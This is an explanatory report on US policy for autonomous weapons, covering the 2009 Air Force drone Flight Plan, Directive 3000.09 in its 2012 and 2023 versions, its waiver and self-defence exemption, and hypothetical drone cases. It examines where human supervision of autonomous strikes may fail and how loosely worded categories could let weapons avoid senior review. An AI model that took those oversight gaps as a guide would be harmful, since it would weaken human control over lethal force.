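The 2009 roadmap states that it does not identify requirements or set aside money for new systems, and that not all of its projections will come true. A working group of specialists produced what it called a "reasoned projection", without implying that anyone had decided to pursue the systems in it.

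In a law for fiscal year 2001, Congress also set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft should have no pilot on board by 2010. The goal did not cover who decided to attack, so a Predator whose crew sat in Nevada and approved every shot would have counted towards it.

### The Air Force Flight Plan of 2009

On 18 May 2009, six weeks after that roadmap, the Air Force completed the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*, the paper that comes closest to proposing autonomous strikes. Michael Donley, the Secretary of the Air Force, and General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, signed the executive summary, which mentions "autonomous-capable operations" but not machines that make lethal decisions. The detail is in an annex, mainly in section 4.6, "Path to Autonomy".

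The planners divided the path into four periods.

| Fiscal years | Main aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Use pilots more efficiently | One pilot controls several drones, with routine flying automated |
| 2010–15 | Speed up innovation | Common interfaces and interchangeable equipment |
| 2015–25 | Fly drones alongside other aircraft | Collision avoidance, formation flight |
| 2025–47 | Full autonomy | Automatic target engagement, swarms, automatic refuelling |

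The last period began in October 2024, when the government's 2025 fiscal year started.

The argument in section 4.6 begins with the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The planners expected computers to complete this cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. People would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Artificial intelligence would let drones make combat decisions and act on them, within legal and policy limits, "without necessarily requiring human input".

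In the next paragraph, the U.S. Air Force made authority for lethal decisions by machines "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions". Those questions included whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances, who would answer for mistakes and what limits to set. The Air Force wanted leaders to discuss them soon, so that their answers would shape the technology.

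The planners also warned that using drones for a nuclear strike might become technically possible before anyone had developed the necessary safeguards. They asked an Air Staff office to work out what role drones should have in the nuclear force, but did not propose an autonomous nuclear strike.

If leaders allowed some autonomy, commanders would set how much a drone had for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. A commander might let drones fly to the battlefield by themselves but require a person to approve each attack. Humans would monitor operations and could override a drone or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously".

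This override may not achieve much at the speeds in the plan. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something simple. In that time, a computer that completes its decision cycle in one microsecond could run 250,000 cycles. The operator could not stop the decision, but might still be able to abort a missile that took several seconds to reach its target. To do so, the operator would have to notice a mistake at once, possibly while supervising many drones, since the plan has one pilot directing a whole swarm.

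The planners also saw that targeting software was not good enough. It usually matched sensor data against templates of known targets, which became slower and harder as the number of target types and conditions grew. Enemies would also find ways to fool it. Autonomous targeting systems would therefore have to learn, and drones might pick up new tactics from others in their swarm. Learning would make human control harder, because a drone's behaviour could change after testing, and the testers could no longer be sure that it matched what they had approved.

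The phrase "autonomous strikes" appears five pages after the promise of an override, in a passage about radio bandwidth. Most large Air Force drones depended on satellite links, which an enemy might jam. The planners wanted to keep developing crewed aircraft alongside drones so that, if the Air Force lacked either secure links or "the political will to use autonomous strikes", it could still threaten an enemy's most important targets.

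This sentence shows that the planners thought an autonomous strike would be most useful when the drone could no longer contact its operator. But section 4.6 describes a human on the loop, and a strike without a communications link would leave the human out of the loop. The planners did not address this conflict.

The Air Force did not assume that the country's leaders would approve automatic target engagement, and it kept crewed aircraft in the plan partly for that reason. The decision was still open, but the Air Force was preparing more for approval than for refusal. It had already put automatic target engagement on the timeline and begun to describe the training and organisation it would need.

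### How the Air Force and the press presented the plan

Lieutenant General David Deptula, the Air Force's intelligence chief, and Colonel Eric Mathewson, who was responsible for carrying out the drone plan, presented it in July 2009. Their slides, *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (Deptula, 2009), include a timeline with entries for "Auto Tgt Engage", "Autonomous Fight" and "Command of Autonomy", and list "Treaties" among the policy steps on the same chart. The Air Force was therefore not hiding the idea, although readers had to decode the abbreviations, and the slides do not state the legal and ethical condition.

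The slides mostly discuss autonomy as a way to save labour. They compare drones to harbour cranes. A conventional port needed four operators for each crane, while an automated one needed one operator for six cranes. Flying 50 continuous Reaper patrols took 570 pilots under the existing system. It would take 250 if one pilot could control up to four aircraft, and 150 if the Air Force also automated half of the patrols. None of these savings required a drone to choose whom to attack. The slides also list "man on the loop" supervision among the plan's assumptions.

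Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) summarised the plan that December. Drones would fly as wingmen to crewed aircraft, "executing autonomous tasks such as employing air-to-air or air-to-ground weapons" as they penetrated dense air defences. It also mentioned automatic take-offs and landings, and a single pilot controlling a swarm.

The plan does include autonomous weapons use, as the magazine reported, but the magazine's summary lists firing a weapon alongside tasks such as landing and avoiding bad weather. The Air Force wanted to demonstrate automatic landing of the Reaper by 2010, while automatic target engagement was at least 15 years away and depended on a political decision. "Employing" a weapon is also ambiguous, since it could mean only releasing a bomb at a target the pilot has selected.

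The Air Force had not decided to let drones kill without a human decision, though a reader of such a summary could easily conclude that it had. The idea was, however, under consideration.

### Plans after 2009

Later planning papers put more emphasis on human decisions. In its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, the Department of Defense still wanted more autonomy, to reduce the number of operators, rely less on fast, constant radio links and make decisions more quickly. But the roadmap also said that developers must take account of policy and public opinion, and that humans would, for the foreseeable future, keep control over decisions to use force and over which individual targets to attack with lethal force.

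The 2011 sentence refers to individual targets, so an order to attack any tank in an area would not be enough. This standard is stricter than the one the department adopted a year later in Directive 3000.09. The 2011 sentence was only a forecast, so it did not prevent the department from adopting the looser rule.

John Canning, a Navy engineer, proposed a middle course in which armed machines could attack other machines without human approval, but people would decide whether to attack people.

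In 2016 the Air Force published a plan for small drones through 2036. It described drones that fly in swarms and drones that work in teams with crewed aircraft, both of which need a good deal of autonomy. The officer who presented the plan said that humans would still decide on airstrikes. But approving every attack would be hardest with a swarm.

The Pentagon's next roadmap gave more detail on how humans and drones would divide the work. C4ISRNET's *New military drone roadmap ambivalent on killer robots* (2018) reported that one of its charts listed an "Armed Wingman/Teammate (Human decision to engage)" as a goal for 2029 to 2042. An armed drone with artificial intelligence could do "the vast majority" of the work of identifying and tracking targets. The human might then make only the final decision, based almost entirely on what the software had found.

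This goal covers much the same years as the last stage of the 2009 Flight Plan. In that plan, the Air Force pictured drones of the 2030s engaging targets automatically under human supervision, but by 2018 the Pentagon pictured armed drones that would wait for a human decision. According to C4ISRNET, the department seemed content to wait for its own assessment and for international talks before going further. States were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva when the roadmap came out.

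The change makes the 2009 plan poor evidence of what the Pentagon intended nine years later. It does not prove that the military had abandoned the earlier idea, because the two papers came from different offices and neither could bind the other.

### What "contemplated" can fairly mean

In 2009 the Air Force contemplated autonomous strikes. Its planners put the capability on a timeline, explained its military value and listed the questions that leaders had to settle first. The service's two top leaders signed the plan, which gives it more weight than a junior officer's speculation or a war-game scenario.

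Saying that the Air Force "planned" such strikes is riskier, because a reader may think of a programme with a budget. The U.S. Air Force called the Flight Plan "actionable", and it lists immediate steps, including better flight simulators, collision avoidance, protected communications and two squadrons for small drones. None of the steps would have let a drone choose and attack a target, and all of them depended on whether the Air Force could find the money. "Approved" or "authorised" would be wrong, since the plan left that decision to others.

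The Flight Plan gave only the Air Force's view. The Department of Defense roadmap of April 2009 covered the whole military and expected a human operator to keep the decision to fire. Both documents are needed to show that the Air Force had taken the idea of strikes without a human decision further than the Pentagon as a whole.

The Air Force mostly described drones that attack without prior approval while a person watches and can intervene. Only the passage about jammed links implies a strike that nobody could stop. Both count as strikes without human approval. It would be misleading to describe the whole plan as removing humans from the loop, because the Air Force promised supervision, or to cite that supervision as proof of human control, because the link could fail.

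## What does US policy require before an autonomous weapon is built or used?

The Air Force's 2009 plan left political and military leaders to decide whether to let drones attack without a human decision. The Pentagon set its policy in November 2012, when Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive did not ban such weapons, but it required three top officials to approve most of them, once before formal development and again before troops could use them. The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023, and that version appears to still be in force as of early December 2026.

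Officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that does not exist, according to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the autonomous weapons directive during its 2023 rewrite, and told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2012 version did not require a human in the loop either, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

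Designers of autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must also follow the law of war, even when software picks the target.

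### Approval before development and again before fielding

A military service that wants an autonomous weapon must first determine whether the weapon needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain defensive weapons supervised by humans and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jammers. For every other autonomous weapon, the Department of Defense requires approval from three officials at each of two stages.

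| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that operators and commanders can exercise it |
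| Time and area of attack | The weapon keeps to what commanders intend, or else breaks off or asks an operator | No separate check |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Failures and hacking | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone watches for changes that could cause failures |
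| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Operators have adequate training and controls they can understand |
| Artificial intelligence | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles | The weapon's use will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

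All three officials must approve a weapon. A working group that includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff helps them prepare the decision.

Formal development begins fairly late. In the largest programmes it starts at Milestone B, when the department commits to engineering a weapon for production, and in others it starts after a review of the preliminary design. A laboratory therefore doesn't need the three officials' approval to build and test a prototype that selects its own targets. But fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so a commander needs the second approval before taking that prototype to war.

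A weapon needs both reviews if the department will develop and then field it. This implies that a drone that a company has already developed with its own money needs only the second review. In that case, the three officials would not separately verify how the drone limits its attacks in time and area, or how its design accounts for the risk to bystanders. The directive's general rules still require tests to give confidence that any autonomous weapon stays within the intended time and area.

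The designers of a drone that hunts a tank column without a link to its operator might limit it to one hour and a 10 km by 10 km area. If it found no tank in that time, it would have to break off, because it could not ask the operator what to do. The officials would also need to know what happens if a bus drives between two tanks. The service could address this with software that recognises buses, or by planning to use the drone only where commanders expect no civilians.

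Under the directive, designers should reduce the chance of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still carries out its mission, but there is no set maximum error rate. The directive specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell how reliable a drone would have to be to be approved.

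The process also depends on services submitting the right weapons. A service must document why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. But the working group must be asked before it advises on whether a weapon needs review, and the directive does not require an independent office to check each exemption. A service that wrongly classified a drone as semi-autonomous could therefore miss the senior review unintentionally.

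### When a change to a weapon requires a new review

The service must repeat both reviews if it changes an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets so much that the original approval no longer covers it, or if it expects substantially different enemy countermeasures. A remotely piloted drone also needs review if new software turns it into an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies.

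Suppose officials have approved a drone to attack tanks in open desert. Sending it into a new environment, such as a city, or adding a new type of target, such as lorries, would seem to be a substantial change. An update that makes the drone better at telling tanks from tractors is harder to classify, because the directive does not define "substantially". Retraining the software on new images may also lead the drone to attack things it ignored before, even if engineers do not rewrite its code.

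Before the weapon is fielded, the three officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But any change after the first operational tests needs suitable testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. If the correction is large enough to require two more senior reviews, approval could take longer than writing the new software.

### The waiver for urgent military need

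The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the review's two stages may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require the officials to complete the review later.

The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the rules on testing or the requirement that designers allow for appropriate human judgment, because those are in other parts of the directive. A waiver would mainly remove each of the three officials' power to stop the weapon.

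The Deputy Secretary can waive the three officials' check that a legal review has taken place, but not the service's duty to carry one out. In 2012, the Department of Defense said that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 text has no such exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires each service to have lawyers review the autonomous weapons it intends to buy or modify.

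### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Under the 2012 directive, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve a weapon at both stages. The department later split the acquisition office in two, and in 2023 it made the head of each new office an approver at one of the stages. The Vice Chairman also replaced the Chairman as an approver.

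The 2023 directive made some of the checks stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its attack within the intended time but did not mention the area, and the 2023 text limits both. The area limit matters for a loitering munition, which at 100 km/h could be 100 km from the commander's intended target area after an hour. The department also added the checks on bystanders, AI principles and rapid reprogramming, set up the working group, and wrote detailed rules for modified weapons.

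Other wording became looser. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. Since 2023, they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is more realistic, because no set of tests can guarantee how a drone will behave in battle, but it is also easier to meet.

Most specialists thought the policy had changed little. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that it clarified the rules without substantially changing them. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the department had not radically changed its policy, but saw this as a missed opportunity and the directive as an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. By contrast, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted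 the 2012 text, described the new version in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update since then. The department also removed a sentence from the directive, which may be one of the most important changes for armed drones.

### What happens when a drone loses its link

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and boats to be designed so that, if communications failed or became poor, they would attack only targets an authorised person had already chosen. A drone that lost its link could still finish an attack on the tank its operator had picked, but it could not select and attack another.

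The rule allowed exceptions. Under the 2012 directive, the three officials could approve weapons that fell outside its standard categories, and a drone designed to find new targets after losing its link would have been one of them. Such a drone would also have met the definition of an autonomous weapon. The rule therefore sent drones of this kind to senior review and specified how designers had to make ordinary armed drones behave when jammed.

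The sentence is absent from the 2023 text, and several other provisions now do parts of its work:

- **The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.** If designers mean a weapon to choose new targets after losing contact, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior review.
- **The limits on time and area.** A weapon that cannot finish its attack as intended must break off or ask an operator. A drone without a link cannot ask, so it must break off.
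- **The rules on failure.** The department counts jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure, and designers must make failures less likely and less harmful.
- **The duties of commanders.** The generals and admirals who run operations must not let anyone use or modify a semi-autonomous drone as an autonomous weapon without the necessary approval.

These provisions usually lead to the same result as the old sentence. Suppose an operator selects one tank, the enemy jams the link, and the tank disappears under a bridge just as a second tank comes into view. A semi-autonomous drone still may not attack the second tank unless the operator had selected a group that includes it.

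The 2012 and 2023 rules differ when a drone does something nobody intended. If an engineer left a search function running and the drone very occasionally attacked a new target after losing its link, the design would have broken the 2012 rule, however rare the fault. Under the 2023 text, the fault is a possible failure, and the designers must reduce the chance of an unintended attack to an acceptable level. The department has thus replaced a fixed rule about the drone's behaviour with one that depends on what people intended and how much risk is acceptable.

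The old rule was also easier to test. An inspector could cut the link, present the drone with a target nobody had selected, and see whether it attacked. Testers can and should still do this, since the 2023 directive calls for realistic tests against enemy countermeasures. But the directive no longer explicitly bars semi-autonomous drones from attacking unselected targets when their link is jammed, which is when commanders would be most tempted to let software choose.

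### How a capable drone can count as semi-autonomous

According to Just Security, some weapons can operate with full autonomy, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in service. Its main example is the Altius drones. Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and arguably met the Pentagon's later definition of an autonomous weapon.

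In other drones, engineering and policy are harder to separate. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the US company AeroVironment, could lose their data link and still pursue a target the operator had selected. Operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. Pursuing a target that a human has chosen is a much more limited ability than choosing one from everything in view.

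The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use. Under its flow chart, a drone whose software could select targets alone therefore does not need senior review if the service trains operators to approve every target, writes this into its procedures, and documents that it intends to use the drone only in this way.

This is less certain because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous. If the drone has a switch marked "automatic attack", the service would struggle to argue that it has no autonomous mode. The answer is less clear if the software includes the same ability but the service has disabled it. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether the drone has a mode *intended* for autonomous use, and the department does not explain whether an ability that nobody plans to use counts.

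Doctrine still restricts the drones' use, because it requires operators to approve each target and commanders may not drop that requirement on their own authority. But new orders can lift that restriction much faster than engineers could add a missing ability. If jamming made the drones useless in a war, the Deputy Secretary could waive senior review, and the service would not have to build anything new. It would still have to test the autonomous mode and have lawyers review the modification, and it might have little evidence of how well the mode worked if it had always kept it switched off.

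### What is public about reviews and waivers

The Pentagon has published very little about how it has used these procedures. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. The news site wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had needed the review or that the department had waived it for any that did. It was also unclear, the site said, whether any weapon had ever gone through the process.

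The 2019 statement is less surprising given that Phalanx, Patriot and similar defences do not need senior review when crews use them within the exemption, and that remotely piloted drones such as the Predator are not autonomous weapons. The department could therefore have operated thousands of armed drones and automatic guns for seven years without starting a review. The statement does not cover the years since, in which the military has taken much more interest in autonomous drones.

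Since then, officials have mostly declined to answer. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that in September 2023, after the rewrite, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive.

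In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the US military had authorised the use of an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but noted that the department had never directly denied using one. It thought the directive most naturally meant that the military does not currently authorise such weapons. The text does not establish this, because it sets out how officials can approve a weapon, not whether they have secretly done so.

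No waiver appears to be on the public record, but given the department's silence, this is weak evidence that nobody has granted one. Congress may know more, since the Secretary must report waivers and approvals to it.

### The update ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. Yearly reviews follow, which CSIS says puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. More than ten years passed between the first version and the second.

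The President did not specify which rules should change. The White House said the update should ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and should fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes setting new terms for AI companies' contracts and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which the department could use to justify a shorter review or an easier waiver.

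Yet the same policy calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". If the department required this during flight, it could hardly approve a drone that attacks without a communications link, because nobody could monitor or correct it. Such a drone might meet the requirement if monitoring before and after a mission were enough. The memorandum does not specify which reading applies, so it is not clear evidence that the President wanted looser rules for autonomous strikes.

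Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, doubted that 90 days were enough. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting US troops. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, hoping another country would then restrict US access to its bases or airspace. Senator Mark Kelly sought to write the 2023 policy into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

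In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and no public text appears to exist as of early December 2026. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a version without releasing it. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, covering sensitive national security issues. That annex could affect autonomous weapons without its contents appearing in any public directive.

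The 2023 directive is valid for up to ten years, as Human Rights Watch noted, so even if an update is late, it can remain in force until 2033 unless the department replaces or cancels it sooner. If the department has already replaced it, the Secretary must tell the defence committees in Congress but need not tell the public.

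## Where does the policy separate self-defence from attack?

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials, but the Pentagon has exempted certain supervised defensive weapons since 2012. It widened the exemption in January 2023. A weapon can now qualify if it is located away from the ship or base it protects, or if it protects a drone. The 2023 wording appears to still be in force as of early December 2026.

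The line between self-defence and attack is fairly clear for ships and bases with people on them. A supervised weapon may stop an incoming attack without senior review, but a weapon that searches for enemy targets needs that review. The Pentagon worded the rule for drones more loosely, and it is uncertain whether a drone may also destroy the launcher that fired at it.

### The wording in 2012 and 2023

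The Department of Defense put the exemption in a single paragraph in 2012. In 2023 it wrote one paragraph for "installations" (bases and similar sites) and "platforms" (ships, aircraft and vehicles) that have people in them, and another for drones.

| | 2012 | 2023, where people are present | 2023, drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
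| Permitted targets | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Purpose | "Local defense" | "Local defense" | "Defending" |
| What the weapon must do | Intercept attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks" | The same | Not specified |
| What it may protect | Crewed installations, and crewed platforms from on board | Installations with personnel and platforms with people aboard, including from a distance | "Operationally deployed" remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels |

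A weapon is exempt from review only if its intended use meets every condition in a column. The same missile launcher could therefore be exempt when it guards an airfield but need review if a military service wants it to hunt enemy aircraft by itself. Commanders may not switch it to the second use without that review.

An operator supervising the weapon must be able to stop it in time, even when it malfunctions, but does not have to approve each strike. The Department of Defense does not specify how many seconds the operator must have.

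The directive does not define "local" defence. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June, defines it as defending a specific area or a valuable physical asset for a set period. The bill, which is not law, also ties the phrase to two common military terms, point defence and platform defence. A gun that guards one airfield during one deployment would qualify. The bill sets no maximum size for the area, so a commander could still argue for a large one.

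Under the 2012 wording, a weapon that protected a ship had to be on that ship. Since 2023 the department has also accepted "networked" defence. For example, an uncrewed boat 5 km from an aircraft carrier could use the carrier's radar data to fire at missiles heading for the carrier, while sailors on the carrier supervise. "Local" must therefore describe the area being protected, because the weapon can be elsewhere.

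The attack must also be "time-critical" or a "saturation" attack, and the directive defines neither term. A missile that reaches a ship 31 seconds after appearing over the horizon is time-critical. A slow, propeller-driven drone is harder to classify. At 50 m/s, a drone detected by radar 10 km away takes 200 seconds to arrive, long enough for an operator who needs ten seconds per decision to examine 20 such drones one by one. A single drone is therefore arguably neither time-critical nor part of a saturation attack, so a weapon meant to shoot down single drones without approval might not qualify. Thirty drones arriving together would be a saturation attack. But a weapon designed to stop thirty drones can also shoot at one, and the department judges the weapon by how its military service intends to use it.

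The exemption for defending sites and vehicles with people in them covers only weapons intercepting an attempted attack, so it does not cover shooting at an aircraft that is only watching. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes fears that drones flying over US bases have been gathering intelligence for foreign governments. A supervised gun that chose and shot down a camera drone by itself would appear to need senior review. A jammer might not, because the Pentagon separately exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

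Vincent reported on a 5 November 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up the purchase and use of counter-drone weapons. Under the memo, officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", and Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The department imposed senior review on itself, so the memo may make officials less willing to insist on it. But the changes Vincent describes do not alter the exemption, and military offices must still send completed legal reviews to the department's General Counsel.

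The list of things a weapon may protect also has gaps. Read literally, the exemption does not cover a robot gun that protects soldiers walking across a field from attacking drones, because the soldiers are neither an installation nor a platform. It would cover the same gun if it protected an empty robot truck beside them. The exemption also leaves out ammunition depots with no staff.

### Does "materiel" include aircraft with people aboard?

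A fighter jet almost certainly counts as "materiel" under the directive, with or without a pilot. The directive's glossary refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the word's meaning. The dictionary defines it broadly, as the items that armed forces need to equip, operate, maintain and support their activities. Older editions gave ships, tanks, self-propelled weapons and aircraft as examples. The definition does not depend on whether anyone is inside.

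Exempt weapons can therefore kill people. Patriot killed airmen by mistake in 2003, but the exemption also covers intended kills. If an enemy fighter attacked a supervised drone, the drone could select the fighter and shoot it down, killing the pilot, without anyone approving the shot. The three officials would not have had to review the drone.

The 2012 wording also allowed this for weapons on crewed ships and aircraft. It barred a weapon from "selecting humans as targets", but not from selecting an aircraft with a human inside. In both versions, the Pentagon required non-lethal force only in the separate exemption for jammers and similar weapons.

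The change from "anything except humans" to "materiel" may have narrowed the exemption slightly. The earlier wording covered buildings, but older editions of the department's dictionary excluded buildings and other fixed property from materiel. If the department still reads the word that way, a concrete radar station may not count as a materiel target, though a radar on a truck would. Gillibrand's bill instead defines a materiel target to cover military aircraft, vehicles, vessels and any "other military object", and excludes only individuals.

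### How far may a drone go to defend itself?

In the paragraph on drones, the Pentagon left out "local", "intercept" and the requirement for a time-critical or saturation attack. The remaining conditions are that an operator supervises the weapon, the target is materiel, and the purpose is to defend a drone on operations. The phrase "vehicles and/or vessels" presumably includes aircraft, since the Pentagon also describes them as "remotely piloted".

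On a narrow reading of self-defence, a drone defends itself only against what is attacking it at that moment, such as a missile or a fighter. A broader reading would also cover things that could soon be used to attack it, including launchers and the radars that guide their missiles. The broadest reading would let the drone destroy air defences all along its route, because any of them might shoot it down.

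The Pentagon seems to have left out the attack condition deliberately, which favours a broader reading. The directive's flow chart, which helps services decide whether a weapon needs review, has the same omission. Its question about crewed platforms and installations mentions time-critical or saturation attacks, but its question about drones does not. The chart is only a rough guide, however, because it leaves "local" and "intercept" out of both questions.

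Armed drones usually fly where somebody may shoot at them. If the policy were read so broadly that destroying any possible threat counted as self-defence, a service could avoid senior review for a drone that hunts air defences by describing the hunt as protection.

Timing also matters. Suppose a launcher 40 km away fires a missile at a drone. At 900 m/s, the missile arrives in about 44 seconds. If the drone immediately fires back with a missile that flies at 300 m/s, its shot reaches the launcher in about 133 seconds, some 89 seconds after the enemy missile has hit or missed. Destroying the launcher therefore cannot stop the first missile, though it may prevent another. Whether that counts as "defending" plausibly depends on how soon the launcher could fire again, but the directive sets no time limit.

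Gillibrand's bill would settle this question. It would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions mostly copied from the Pentagon's exemptions, but it replaces the exemption for defending drones with one for "Interception of surface-to-air missiles". A drone could then shoot down such a missile but could not select and strike the launcher on its own. The new exception does not cover missiles fired by enemy aircraft. It does not mention an operator either, but another part of the bill would require an accountable person with the practical ability to stop the system.

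### Six cases

The table compares several uses of a hypothetical armed drone with a ship's gun and a loitering munition. The drone is near enemy air defences. Its software can choose targets and fire, and an operator watching over a radio link can stop it. "Review" means the weapon needs senior review.

| Case | 2012 | 2023 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile while the crew supervises | Exempt | Exempt | It intercepts an attack on a crewed ship |
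| The drone shoots down an interceptor missile aimed at it | Review | Exempt | The 2012 version protected only crewed platforms |
| The drone strikes the launcher | Review | Unclear | "Defending" has no definition |
| The drone fires on the launcher's crew | Review | Review | People are not materiel |
| The drone keeps choosing targets after losing its link | Review | Review | Nobody can stop it |
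| A loitering munition searches for radars and attacks them | Review | Review | It searches for targets instead of defending something |

In all six cases, software selects the target. If an operator selected it instead, and the weapon had no autonomous mode, the weapon would not need senior review, even if the target were a person.

The case for exempting a drone that strikes missile launchers from review is strongest if the launcher has just fired and is about to fire again, and weakest if the drone finds it while searching. A cautious military service would request review for a drone meant to strike launchers without human approval, but the service itself first judges whether review is needed.

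A strike on a launcher may kill its crew, but the drone's target is still the launcher. If the crew members run from the launcher and the drone follows them, they have become the target. Only the second case is certain to need review, although the same number of people could die in both.

A drone designed to keep selecting targets while an enemy jams its radio link does not meet the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon. The operator must be able to step in even when the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure, so having a radio link is not enough. A drone that stops selecting targets when the link drops can remain exempt, but it cannot shoot down missiles that appear after the jamming starts. It could still jam a missile's radar, because the separate exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require supervision.

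Israel's Harpy is a munition that hunts radars. The exemption covers materiel targets, which include radars, but Harpy doesn't qualify because it searches for radars that may not be attacking anyone. If such a munition has no link to an operator, it also lacks the required supervision. A supervised version that flew ahead of a group of drones would be harder to classify. The military service using it could argue that destroying radars defends the drones behind it, and only a narrow reading of "defending" would rule this out.

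### Outside the exemption means review, not prohibition

The Pentagon does not forbid autonomous weapons that fall outside the self-defence exemption. The three officials could approve a drone that hunts radars, fires on soldiers or keeps fighting without a communications link, if it met the directive's other standards. The Deputy Secretary could also waive their review.

Exempt weapons are still subject to the ordinary purchasing process and to the directive's general rules on testing, legal review and human judgment.

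The exemption also affects what Congress learns. *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defence policy law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the Pentagon must send the defence committees an unclassified notice of every waiver, though it may add a classified annex. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. A weapon that its service considers exempt needs no waiver, so the committees receive no such notice. If the service has stretched the meaning of "defending", the committees would have to find out in some other way.

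### Self-defence in the rules of engagement and in law

Neither of the exemption's two paragraphs contains the word "self-defence". The exemption determines whether a weapon needs senior review. Soldiers and lawyers use the word for other questions, such as whether a unit may fire, which is set by the rules of engagement.

Under the 2005 US standing rules of engagement, the best-known public version, commanders have both a right and a duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not have to mean immediate. The response must be necessary and proportionate, but it may include shooting at the attacker.

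Self-defence under these rules covers much more than the exemption does. If a sniper fires on a platoon from a rooftop, the soldiers may shoot back. The robot that Gordon Johnson described in 2003 would return a gunman's fire in response to the same hostile act, but it would still need senior review because its target is a person. Commanders may also act on hostile intent before anyone has fired, as the captain of the Vincennes believed he was doing in 1988. Under the exemption for crewed ships, by contrast, the weapon must be intended to intercept an attempted attack.

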